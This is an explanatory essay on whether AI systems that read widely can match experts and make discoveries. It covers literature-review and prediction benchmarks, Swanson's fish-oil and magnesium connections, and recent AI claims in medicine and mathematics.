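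A harder task is to write a short review that draws on many papers. Also in 2024, Akari Asai and colleagues tested OpenScholar, which searches 45 million open-access papers and then checks and revises its own draft. Researchers wrote 108 questions in computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine, and spent about an hour on average writing an answer to each. Sixteen experts compared the human and machine answers. They preferred OpenScholar's answers 70 per cent of the time when it wrote them with GPT-4o, and 51 per cent of the time when it used a small model with 8 billion parameters. They preferred answers from GPT-4o without the search system only 32 per cent of the time, and it invented most of its references.

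GPT-4o went from usually losing to the experts to usually beating them once it could look things up. OpenScholar's answers were much longer than the experts' and covered more papers, which the judges liked. The experts might have covered more if they had spent a week on each answer instead of an hour. Judges also can't easily see what an answer has left out unless they know the literature better than the person who wrote it.

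Systematic reviews in medicine make omissions easier to see, because reviewers aim to find every relevant trial. In 2025 Christian Cao and colleagues reported on otto-SR, a system that uses language models to screen studies and extract their data. It kept about 97 per cent of the relevant studies, compared with 82 per cent for pairs of human reviewers working in the usual way. The two were about equally good at excluding irrelevant studies. The system also extracted data more accurately, at 93 per cent against 80 per cent. Screening thousands of abstracts is tedious, so one would expect a machine that doesn't get tired to do best at tasks like this.

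Machines have done less well at interpreting evidence. Kosmos, a system that Ludovico Mitchener and colleagues described in late 2025, reads papers and analyses data for hours before it writes a report. Independent scientists checked 102 statements from its reports. They judged about 82 per cent of the statements about the literature to be accurate, but only 58 per cent of those that combined several pieces of evidence into an interpretation. The scientists didn't check human reports in the same way, and human interpretations are often wrong too.

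### Predicting what a study will find

Someone who has mastered a field should be able to guess how an experiment will turn out. Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues tested this in 2024 with BrainBench. They took abstracts from recent neuroscience papers and wrote a second version of each that changed only the result, for example so that activity in a brain region went down instead of up. The task was to pick the version with the real result, so choosing at random would score about 50 per cent.

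The 171 neuroscientists got 63 per cent right on average, and those with the most expertise in the topic of a given abstract got 66 per cent. Fifteen language models averaged 81 per cent. The researchers calculated the probability each model assigned to each version, token by token, and counted the more probable version as the model's answer. The researchers also looked for signs that the models had memorised the abstracts and found none.

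This is an impressive margin over specialists in their own field, but later work by some of the same researchers makes it harder to interpret. They trained a tiny model of 124 million parameters on neuroscience papers alone, and it did about as well as the human experts. They also trained models on the same papers with the characters in reverse order, and these did about as well as models trained on the normal text. The task evidently requires neither wide reading nor anything much like human reading. Results in neuroscience follow patterns, and a program can learn many of these patterns from a large number of papers without understanding why they hold.

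For practical purposes this may not matter. A scientist choosing between two experiments would want the better forecast, wherever it came from. She would probably do better still to combine it with her own. In a related study by Felipe Yáñez and colleagues, people were less accurate than the models on average, but adding their judgements to the models' improved accuracy because people and models made different mistakes.

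A similar test in another field shows that reading widely doesn't by itself give a model this ability. In 2025 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues asked experts and models which of two ideas for improving an AI system had worked better when researchers tried both. Experts in language technology were right 49 per cent of the time on ideas from their field, no better than a coin toss. A version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained on thousands of earlier pairs and combined with a search system was right 64 per cent of the time. But OpenAI's o3, then a leading model, had no such training and did no better than chance over the full set of questions, even with the same search system.

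### Judging what is worth doing

All of these tests use questions with known answers. A researcher also has to judge which approach to try, whether the evidence is strong enough, and when to give up. King lists "the identification of questions that are important rather than merely tractable" among the things people still do better.

Experts can misjudge a research idea before anyone has tried it. In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues had experts in language technology rate research ideas without knowing who had written them. The experts rated a model's ideas as more novel than other experts' ideas. In a follow-up, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea. When other experts reviewed the finished work, scores fell much more for the model's ideas than for the human ones, and the model's advantage disappeared.

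In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had AI agents carry out entire research projects. An agent is a language model that can run programs and use other tools for long periods without help. They gave each of two agents the question from a different team's paper, which had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so neither agent could have read the answer. Some of the researchers behind the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a conference.

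One question was how a chatbot's personality traits are organised and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when the data going into a certain kind of prediction program has changed so much that its predictions are no longer reliable. Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional money for computing. They could search the web and send drafts to several automated reviewers.

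The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, fixed crashed computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. They needed people only for logistics, such as passwords, a software bug and a request to make the writing clearer. The researchers were impressed by the literature surveys and noticed that the agents' first hypotheses were much like their own. Most of the researchers' collaborators had wrongly predicted that the agents would get stuck on technical errors.

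But the authors rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, the lowest possible score. The agents had tested good ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, got no useful results, and dropped the ideas. One agent tried a few signals that might reveal a change in the data and concluded that no such signal could work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

A lack of time or money doesn't explain this. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, and both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. The automated reviewers also warned them, raising many of the objections that human reviewers later made. The agent with the unsuccessful signals had even noted, in its final review of its own paper, that testing six of them didn't prove the point. The agents mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of running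 a better experiment. They resembled the models that could define a concept and recognise a bad example of it, but not produce a good one.

The agents' papers also cited far fewer sources than the originals, 16 against 52 for one question and 36 against 69 for the other, even though the model had read most of the relevant literature in training and could search for the rest.

The study has serious limits. It covers only two questions in one field. The reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers, so they may have preferred their own approach. However, they were confident in their verdicts, and they objected to basic faults rather than to an unfamiliar approach. The comparison was also the hardest kind for the agents, which lost to specialists working in their own field with far more time. No human outsider tried to answer the same questions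 in six days, and most would surely have failed as well.

To see whether a different model would do better, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own software to run it. The model failed in nearly all the same ways. They plan to test newer models. Machine-written papers have passed peer review elsewhere, including one of three that a Japanese company submitted to a workshop in 2025. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that reviewing at AI conferences depends heavily on chance. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer who submits enough papers will eventually get one accepted.

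### Results by ability

The figures for synthesis, prediction and reliability come from two-year-old models, and current models would probably score higher. The human figures would be about the same today, unless the experts used the models.

| Ability | Test | Human figure | Machine figure | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Hard factual questions answered from memory (AA-Omniscience) | None | 68% right (Claude Fable 5.1) | October 2026 |
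| Breadth | Biology, physics and chemistry questions (GPQA Diamond) | About 70% for experts with PhDs | 96% (GPT-6 Astra) | Experts 2024, machine September 2026 |
| Breadth | Questions from specialists in over a hundred subjects (HLE-Diamond) | None | 80% (Claude Fable 5.2) | Autumn 2026 |
| Synthesis | Short literature reviews, judged by experts | Preferred 30% of the time or less | Preferred 70% of the time (OpenScholar with GPT-4o) | 2024 |
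| Prediction | Picking the real result of a neuroscience study (BrainBench) | 63% | 81% | 2024 |
| Research judgement | Papers on two open questions, scored out of 6 (Kirgis and colleagues) | None under the same conditions | 2 and 1 (Claude Opus 4.8) | 2026 |
| Reliability | Share of attempted answers that were right, on biology papers | 74% | 85% (PaperQA2) | 2024 |

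## What could a reader of everything do that no specialist can?

In most of those tests, every question belonged to somebody's field, so there was a specialist for the machine to beat. But some questions belong to no single field, and a specialist may never think to ask them. Someone who had mastered every field could join findings from literatures that don't cite each other, apply a method from one field to another, notice where two fields contradict each other, recognise when one field has already solved another's problem, and identify what nobody has studied. People have occasionally done each of these, often because one person happened to know two fields.

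To apply a method from one field in another, a reader has to see that two problems have the same form. Good's work on how many species a butterfly collector has missed applies equally well to words. In 1976 the statisticians Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted used this kind of reasoning on Shakespeare, whose works contain 31,534 different words, 14,376 of which appear only once. They estimated that he knew at least 35,000 more.

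Contradictions between fields can last for decades. Medical guidance long held that droplets larger than 5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) soon fall to the ground. Physicists who study aerosols knew that much larger droplets can float, and that a 5-micron one takes about half an hour to fall from head height in still air. Linsey Marr, an engineer who worked on both aerosols and disease, noticed the conflict years before the Covid-19 pandemic. She and her colleagues later traced the mistake to tuberculosis research, in which 5 microns was roughly the largest size that could get deep into the lungs.

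A researcher who doesn't know that another field has solved a problem may solve it again. In 1994 Mary Tai published a way to measure the area under a patient's blood sugar curve by cutting it into strips with straight tops and adding up their areas. She called it Tai's model, but it is the trapezoidal rule, which calculus students learn and which Babylonian astronomers used more than 2,000 years ago to track Jupiter. The medical journal's reviewers evidently missed this too, though readers soon wrote in and pointed it out.

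Gaps are harder to see, because a neglected subject has few papers to draw attention to it. Thomas Stoeger and colleagues reported in 2018 that more than 90 per cent of papers on human genes were about fewer than 10 per cent of the genes. Researchers had mostly kept working on genes that had been easy to study decades earlier. But a gap in the literature doesn't prove that nobody has looked, because a drug company may have studied a neglected gene, found nothing useful and not published the results.

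### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago who was not a doctor, made the best-known deliberate attempt to join separate literatures. He coined the phrase "undiscovered public knowledge". Bekhuis (2006) explains it in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* as published knowledge that stays buried because researchers in different fields are unaware of one another. Such knowledge is a conclusion that follows from published findings nobody has yet put together.

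Swanson's first example, in 1986, concerned Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the small arteries of the fingers close, so that the fingers turn white and numb. His method links a possible treatment or cause, A, to a disease, C, through something they have in common, B. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a later discovery tool, describes how he searched. In outline, the steps were:

1. Swanson started with C, Raynaud's syndrome, and found a few reports that patients had unusually thick blood and unusually stiff red blood cells.
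2. He took these properties of the blood as B, and looked for articles about them whose titles didn't mention Raynaud's.
3. Some of these articles showed that dietary fish oil makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible, which gave him A.
4. He put the two sets of findings together and proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

As far as Swanson could tell, nobody had proposed this before. Doctors who studied Raynaud's and nutritionists who studied fish oil had no particular reason to read each other's work.

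A search like this, which starts from a disease and looks for anything that might bear on it, is called open discovery. In closed discovery, a researcher already suspects that A and C are connected and looks for the B terms that would explain how. Swanson and the neuroscientist Neil Smalheiser later wrote a program called Arrowsmith to help with both. It compared the titles of articles about A with those of articles about C and listed the words they shared. A person then had to decide which words were meaningful.

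### Testing the fish oil hypothesis

Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah tested fish oil on 32 patients and published the results in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). Patients took 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, and the researchers timed how long the cold took to stop blood flowing in a finger. In the fish oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes after six weeks.

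Swanson had already seen an early report of the trial. In a letter to a journal, *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989), he wrote that it supported his main point, that separate literatures can be a source of new knowledge.

The trial is weaker support than this suggests. Fish oil helped patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs on its own, but not those whose Raynaud's came with another disease. Among the primary patients who had an attack in the first test, the researchers could no longer induce one at a later visit in five of the 11 on fish oil, compared with one of the nine on olive oil. They reported a p-value of 0.05 for this difference. But if fish oil did nothing, and six of these 20 patients were going to improve anyway, chance would put at least five of the six in the fish oil group about one time in eight.

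Kremer might also have had the idea without Swanson. He had published a trial of fish oil for rheumatoid arthritis in 1985, and rheumatologists often treat Raynaud's as well.

Few researchers followed up the result. Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, found only five papers on both Raynaud's and fish oil. Three were about mining text for discoveries, including Swanson's original article. The fourth was the 1989 trial, and the fifth found no significant effect in patients whose Raynaud's was part of a rare blood vessel disease. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine in the treatment of Raynaud's* (2009) pooled randomised trials, including three of fatty acids, and found no significant benefit from any of the nutritional supplements. Most of the trials were poor, so this doesn't show that Swanson was wrong, but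 his hypothesis, though new and sensible, still lacks good evidence.

### Magnesium and migraine

Swanson's second example had more evidence behind it from the start. *A Second Example of Mutually Isolated Medical Literatures* (1989) describes 11 connections between migraine and magnesium, which he found by analysing 65 articles about migraine and 63 about magnesium. The two literatures rarely cited each other. One connection involved spreading depression, a wave of reduced electrical activity that crosses the surface of the brain and probably plays a part in the early stage of a migraine. Other researchers had shown that magnesium can stop these waves. Another connection involved stress, which can bring on migraines and also makes the body lose magnesium. Swanson suggested that a shortage of magnesium might be one cause of migraine.

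Doctors have tested this idea much more than the one about fish oil, with mixed results. The review *Dietary Modulation of Migraine* describes two trials from 1996. In one, 81 adults took either 600 milligrams of magnesium a day or a placebo for 12 weeks. The frequency of attacks fell by 41.6 per cent with magnesium and 15.8 per cent with the placebo. In the other, 69 people took either a somewhat lower dose of a different magnesium compound or a placebo. About 29 per cent of each group improved substantially, and the magnesium group had more side effects.

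Dominguez, Veronese and colleagues (2025), in *Magnesium and Migraine*, are more positive about the evidence as a whole and conclude that magnesium works. In one study they describe, doctors gave magnesium by drip to people having a migraine. Nearly everyone's pain at least halved, but the relief lasted a full day for 86 per cent of those who had been low in magnesium, against 16 per cent of the others. This is roughly what we would expect if Swanson was right. However, some studies have found normal levels of magnesium in the blood of people with migraine, so a shortage can't be the whole explanation.

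### Too many leads

An inference from A to B to C can be wrong even when both links are real. After a heart attack, people with many irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so drugs that reduced irregular heartbeats seemed likely to save lives. Doctors had such drugs in the 1980s, but in a large trial of two of them, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats but could also cause fatal ones.

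An even bigger problem is the number of chains. Wren had a program go through 12.9 million records in MEDLINE, the main part of PubMed, and link any two genes, drugs, diseases or other terms that appeared in the same title or abstract. This produced 10.9 million links among 112,805 terms, an average of about 190 per term, but some terms had vastly more. "Blood" was in 17.5 per cent of the records, so almost anything linked to blood is two steps from most of medicine. Wren argued that finding indirect connections is therefore trivial, and that the hard part is working out which are worth examining.

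One way to do this is to give less weight to links that could easily be coincidences. If P(A) and P(B) are the shares of records that mention each term, and P(AB) is the share that mention both, the strength of the link is

M(A,B) = P(AB) / (P(A) × P(B))

If two terms each appear in 10 per cent of records, they should appear together in 1 per cent by chance alone. If they appear together in 3 per cent, M is 3. Wren scored an indirect connection by taking the weaker of its two links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, and averaging over all the B terms that A and C share:

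score(A,C) = average of min(M(A,B), M(B,C))

The new score ranked more specific connections higher. For capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies hot, counting shared terms put calcium and neurons near the top, while the new score put substances that carry pain signals there.

The new score did not help with Swanson's discoveries. When Wren counted shared terms, fish oil came 1,025th on the list for Raynaud's and magnesium came 166th on the list for migraine. With the new score, they fell to 1,512th and 458th. A researcher who checked one lead on the Raynaud's list per working day would have taken four to six years to reach fish oil, and few would have kept going that long. Not all of the leads above it were false, since some were connections that doctors already knew about and others may be good ideas that nobody has tested.

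Some connections a program finds are unhelpful because doctors already know them. *Scientific Discovery by Machine Intelligence* (Trugenberger, 2015) describes an experiment for the drug company Merck in which a program searched about 115,000 PubMed abstracts and other documents for new signs of diabetes and obesity. Blood sugar control and insulin, which any medical student could have suggested, ranked near the top of its list.

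Bekhuis pointed out that most builders of such programs tested them by checking whether they could reproduce Swanson's discoveries. That is a poor test, because a builder can adjust a program until it finds two known answers. Bekhuis suggested giving a program only the literature published before a certain date and checking whether it could predict what researchers found afterwards.

### Fifty million pairs

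The number of possible connections between specialties grows much faster than the number of specialties. Among n specialties, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, so 10,000 specialties would form about 50 million pairs and 167 billion triples.

Because of the burden of knowledge, few people know more than two or three specialties well. Someone who knows three can look for connections in only three of the 50 million pairs that 10,000 specialties form. The world has roughly nine million researchers, so even if each of them knew two specialties, and no two people knew the same two, they would cover only 18 per cent of the pairs. They actually cover far fewer, because people who learn a second specialty usually choose one close to their first. A reader who had mastered all 10,000 could consider every pair.

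The economist Martin Weitzman built a theory of economic growth on this arithmetic in his 1998 paper *Recombinant Growth*. He compared inventors to plant breeders, who cross varieties to get new ones and can then cross those too. Suppose a society has 100 ideas and 1 per cent of all pairs produce a useful new one. The 4,950 pairs give it about 50 new ideas, which it can combine with one another and with the original 100. The total goes from 100 to 150, then 212, 324, 624 and 2,044. The growth rate soon starts to rise, so the number of ideas eventually grows faster than money would at any fixed rate of compound interest.

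No economy grows like that. Weitzman's explanation was that somebody has to develop and test each combination, which takes time and money. Eventually there are so many possible ideas that more make no difference, and growth depends on how much a society spends on developing them.

Medicine might reach this limit quickly if a machine started suggesting connections. Suppose 5,000 of the 50 million pairs, or one in 10,000, contain a connection worth testing. A machine recognises 90 per cent of these and wrongly recommends 1 per cent of the other pairs. It would produce 4,500 good leads and about 500,000 bad ones, so fewer than one in 100 would be good. Testing them all in small trials at $200,000 each would cost about $100 billion.

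If the machine wrongly recommended only one pair in 10,000, it would produce about 5,000 bad leads, and nearly half of all its leads would be good. Better judgement would help far more than more ideas. Language models have shown on neuroscience abstracts that they can predict how a study will turn out. That ability could be very valuable if it also works for connections that nobody has thought of.

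### Unusual combinations in successful papers

In 2013 Brian Uzzi, Benjamin Jones and colleagues looked for evidence that unusual combinations matter. They recorded every pair of journals that appeared together in the reference lists of 17.9 million papers, then compared how often each pair occurred with how often it would have if the citations had been shuffled at random. Two physics journals would appear together more often than chance, while a physics journal and a nursing journal would probably do so less often.

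A paper counted as conventional if its typical pair was common, and as containing unusual combinations if its rarest pairs were less common than chance would predict. A paper could meet both criteria. It counted as a hit if it was among the most cited 5 per cent after eight years.

| | With unusual combinations | Without unusual combinations |
|---|---|---|
| More conventional papers | 9.1% were hits | 5.8% were hits |
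| Less conventional papers | 5.3% were hits | 2.1% were hits |

The most successful papers were mostly conventional but included some unusual combinations. Papers with unusual combinations and little conventional grounding did hardly better than the 5 per cent average. Judging by citations, a reader who jumps between distant fields without a firm base in one of them has no great advantage. Citations are only a rough guide, though, since a paper can attract them for being fashionable or wrong.

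Uzzi and colleagues also found that teams were 37.7 per cent more likely than people working alone to add unusual combinations to familiar material. This fits Wiener's preference for teams whose members know something about each other's fields.

### Clues in old abstracts

In 2019 Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues ran the kind of test Bekhuis had suggested, in materials science. They trained a simple program on 3.3 million abstracts and gave it no other information about chemistry or physics. The program assigned each word a list of 200 numbers, with similar lists for words that appear in similar contexts. The researchers then looked for materials whose numbers were closest to those for "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity.

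A material's name could end up close to "thermoelectric" even if the two had never appeared in the same abstract, because both appeared near the same words. This is Swanson's method with thousands of B terms at once and no person choosing among them.

To test the predictions, the researchers trained the program only on abstracts from before a given year, and repeated this for many different years. Its top 50 materials were about eight times as likely as randomly chosen ones to be studied as thermoelectrics within five years. One of the best thermoelectrics known, a compound of copper, gallium and tellurium, would have been among its top five suggestions four years before anyone published on it.

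This shows that the abstracts contained useful clues, but scientists may not have overlooked them. The test rewarded the program for naming materials that scientists later studied, and they may have chosen those materials because they noticed the same patterns. A program that perfectly predicted what scientists would do next would save them some time, but it wouldn't show them anything they would otherwise miss.

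In 2023, Jamshid Sourati and James Evans tried to predict discoveries using networks that included scientists as well as materials, drugs and diseases. If many scientists have worked on both a material and subjects related to a property, one of them will probably soon connect the material to the property. Adding the scientists improved predictions by up to 400 per cent over programs that used only the content of papers, and helped most on subjects with little literature.

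Sourati and Evans then reversed the approach, using the networks to search for connections that looked plausible from the content of papers but that few scientists were in a position to notice. They called these "alien" hypotheses. They checked the suggestions for thermoelectrics against physics calculations, and those for drugs against data on how proteins interact. Many looked promising. But they couldn't check the hypotheses against later discoveries, because they had chosen ones that scientists were unlikely to pursue, so only new experiments can show how many are right.

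### Breadth and insight

Knowing more fields also gives a reader more irrelevant things to consider. King writes that AI systems have traditionally struggled to work out which knowledge matters to a problem. He thinks science is easier for them than everyday life because a scientific problem mainly requires its direct scientific context, so a system can ignore such things as vegetables and politics. This is often true, but until 1986 fish oil was also outside the direct context of Raynaud's. A machine that kept to the obvious context would have missed Swanson's connection between the two, but if it had considered everything, it would also have had to deal with Wren's thousand other leads.

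Specialists also notice distinctions that outsiders would miss. A search of titles for "Raynaud's" doesn't separate the primary form from the secondary. A rheumatologist knows that the secondary form often comes with diseases that damage the blood vessels, so she might have guessed that thinner blood would help those patients less. If the 1989 trial had included only patients with secondary Raynaud's, it would probably have found nothing, and Swanson's example would be much less famous.

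There is some evidence that outsiders can solve problems that specialists can't. Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani studied 166 scientific problems that companies had posted on a website with a prize for the best solution, usually after their own researchers had failed to solve them. People were more likely to win when the problem was further from their own field. However, the companies had already defined each problem clearly and could judge the answers. Bad ideas from outsiders did them little harm, and they needed only one good one.

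Another study, of mathematicians, suggests that the value of breadth depends on how fast a field is moving. When the Soviet Union collapsed, a great deal of Soviet mathematics suddenly reached the West, and some areas changed much faster than others. Florenta Teodoridis and colleagues reported in 2019 that generalists did better in the slower areas, where they could bring in ideas from elsewhere, while specialists did better in the faster ones, where others struggled to keep up.

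Both studies are about people, who have to give up some depth to gain breadth because their time is limited. A machine that knew every field as well as its specialists do would have both, so it might do better than any human generalist.

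## Have machines made discoveries by connecting what they have read?

In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and a biophysicist by training, why language models hadn't already done this. Patel said that they had memorised almost everything people had written but had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He thought that even a moderately intelligent person with that much in memory would notice when two things caused the same symptom, and would see a possible cure. Swanson had made a connection of this kind with his idea about fish oil, after reading far less than the models had.

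If the argument for a machine that reads everything is right, we should expect machines to make discoveries by connecting what they have read. People have given at least five explanations for why they haven't, and these lead to different predictions.

### Why there might have been no discoveries

The economist Tyler Cowen joked in 2023 that models had probably made such connections and "we just haven't asked them". Chatbots do what their users request, and few users ask them to look for new treatments without naming a disease. If Cowen was right, discoveries should appear as soon as people ask for them systematically, even without better models. By 2025 he was less sure, calling his answer "less clear today" in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question*. He also passed on Dwarkesh Patel's report that nobody had given Patel a good answer.

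The essayist Gwern, in *LLM Daydreaming*, blamed two differences between models and people. A model's parameters stay fixed while people use it, so it can't learn from its own thoughts. It also does nothing between requests, whereas people's minds wander, and they sometimes have their best ideas while thinking about something else. Gwern suggested imitating this with a program that runs in the background:

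1. The program picks two pieces of stored knowledge at random.
2. A model looks for a connection between them that isn't obvious.
3. A second model scores the idea for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. The program saves the best ideas, so that it can combine them with others later.

Nearly all pairs would produce nothing useful. Gwern guessed that testing them might make a model up to about 20 times as expensive to run, which few users would pay for an occasional insight. If this explanation is right, discoveries should come from systems left running without a particular question, and hardly ever from ordinary chats.

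Models may also be bad at combining facts they learned from separate documents. In the experiments with invented spouses and birthplaces, they did this poorly unless they could write out the intermediate step or had both facts in front of them. If that was the obstacle, discoveries should have become more common once developers trained models to reason in writing and search for documents, at least when the problem gives some clue about which facts to combine.

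A fourth possibility is that connections are easy to find but hard to test. Wren's program ranked more than a thousand other leads above fish oil, and a doctor can't run a thousand trials. If so, discoveries should come first in subjects where claims are easier to check. Mathematics is the obvious example because, as King points out, mathematicians establish claims by proof, without physical experiments.

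Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, had a more fundamental objection. In *The Einstein AI model*, he recalled that he had been an excellent student who could predict what would be on the exam, but was shocked to find himself a mediocre researcher. He thought developers were training models to be the same kind of student. A model learns to give the answer people expect, but Copernicus had to reject what was in every textbook. Wolf called what models do "manifold filling", meaning filling the gaps between things people already know.

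Wolf expected a model to soon produce a mathematical proof more elegant than any by the best mathematicians, but said this wouldn't change his mind. He would be impressed by a model that asked a question nobody had thought of. He told Fortune (2025) that playing Go well is less of an achievement than inventing Go.

### Two systems that propose treatments

Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, both announced in 2025, were early attempts to get models to do in medicine what Patel had described. King cites 2026 papers on both.

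Co-Scientist uses several agents that propose, debate and rank hypotheses, and refine the best ones. Its most striking result was in microbiology. Some bacteria carry stretches of DNA that spread like viruses. This DNA can build a shell for itself, but the shell needs a tail to get into another cell. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London wanted to know how the same DNA had got into many species that are not closely related. After years of experiments, they had worked out that it takes tails from different viruses, and that the tail determines which species it can enter. They had not yet published this when they gave Co-Scientist the question and some background. Two days later, it ranked the same explanation first.

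So the laboratory had checked the answer before the machine gave it, which is about as good as a check can be. But the machine had less to work out than the laboratory did. *New Scientist* pointed out that an earlier paper by the same group, which Co-Scientist could read, had already reported that this DNA uses tails from viruses. Penadés agreed that the pieces were in print, and said that the system had put them together. That makes it a fair example of undiscovered public knowledge, although all the pieces came from one small field and the people asking the question had written some of them.

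Co-Scientist also suggested existing drugs that might treat a type of leukaemia. Experts chose which of its suggestions to test, and some of the drugs slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in the laboratory, though many drugs that do this later fail in patients.

FutureHouse gave Robin the name of a disease, dry macular degeneration, which gradually destroys central vision. Robin read the literature and proposed helping cells at the back of the eye clear away waste. It listed drugs that might do this, and human scientists tested some of them on cells in a dish. Robin then analysed the results and suggested a further experiment and more drugs. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe as eye drops for glaucoma.

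FutureHouse said that nobody had proposed ripasudil for this disease before. That may be true of the drug itself, but scientists had been studying other drugs of the same class for macular degeneration for years, so Robin's suggestion was a small step from published work. Nobody has shown that ripasudil helps patients with the disease, and the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for Swanson's fish oil was by 1989.

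### Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed more than a thousand problems, many of them easy to state. Thomas Bloom, a British mathematician, lists them on a website and records which ones are still open. The problems have become a popular test for AI.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them, which Bloom, who runs a website listing the problems, had missed. When his website lists a problem as open, it means only that he doesn't know of a solution. Bloom called Weil's announcement "a dramatic misinterpretation", according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

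Weil was wrong about what GPT-5 had done, but its work was still useful. The solutions were in scattered papers, sometimes in different terminology, and the people most interested in the problems hadn't found them. A machine that reads everything ought to be good at finding such solutions, and GPT-5 clearly found these mostly because of its breadth. The mathematician Terence Tao thought literature searches like these were the most immediate use of AI in his subject.

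New proofs followed within months, though it wasn't always obvious how new they were. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 produced a proof for problem 281 on Bloom's list. Soon afterwards, somebody noticed that an answer also followed from two theorems that had been in print for decades. Erdős had helped to prove one of them but had evidently not connected the two. An alert enough reader could have solved the problem that way, but GPT-5.2 reasoned its way to a different proof.

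The best-known new result concerns a problem that Erdős posed in 1946. He asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when a given number of points are placed on a flat surface. With seven points the maximum is 12 pairs, using the corners and centre of a regular hexagon. The hard part is working out how fast the maximum grows as the number of points becomes very large. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a general-purpose model had solved the problem, as Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows AI news closely, called it the "first truly impressive math result" from an AI in *AI #169*.

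The same Axios article describes a more conventional way of checking such work. Axiom, a start-up, had published its system's proofs in peer-reviewed journals, each with a version that a computer could check. Ken Ono, Axiom's founding mathematician, said the system had sometimes produced a complete, machine-checked proof for an open research problem in about 24 hours.

### Results that used other people's ideas

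In August 2026 OpenAI released ten results by a version of its Astra model, on problems in geometry, group theory, cryptography and other subjects. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. People then used the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and the model translated each one into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

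OpenAI said that no one had made progress on the main results of the problems for at least a decade. Experts who read the nearly 250-page paper disagreed, telling Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from the recent literature without citing them properly.

If the experts are right, this makes the two results less original, but it is also fairly good evidence that the model was connecting what it had read. It apparently took mathematicians' recent ideas and extended them far enough to answer the question. Mathematicians do this all the time and are expected to say whose ideas they used. Lean can't help with that, because it accepts valid proofs whether or not they cite anyone.

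A more serious dispute followed in September, when OpenAI published a claimed solution to one case of the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem is whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions, and there is a $1 million prize for settling it. OpenAI said its model worked on the solution for about 88 hours and spent another 17 formalising and checking it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the same problem, alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this (Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026)).

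### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. If each group answers one problem, about one problem in 11 led to a published result. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot.

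Some of the claims would be extraordinary if correct. One manuscript claims to prove that no nontrivial zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. This is much weaker than the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all these zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2, but mathematicians had never proved such a bound for any number below 1. Another manuscript claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, an important open question about which problems computers can solve even approximately.

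About 42 per cent of the main results come with a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A Lean proof is very strong evidence that the argument has no gaps. But somebody still has to check that the Lean statement means the same as the original problem, because a slightly different and much easier statement can be proved by mistake.

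For the rest, readers depend on checks by OpenAI and by any mathematicians who have time. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction in the two others that relied on it. It also revised 14 more. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports a company representative's estimate that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification. An independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release said it includes solutions to hundreds of open questions, but the group has not endorsed the findings.

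Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, which may be serious. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve, because without them nobody outside the company can tell whether the model does well on most kinds of problem or only on a few.

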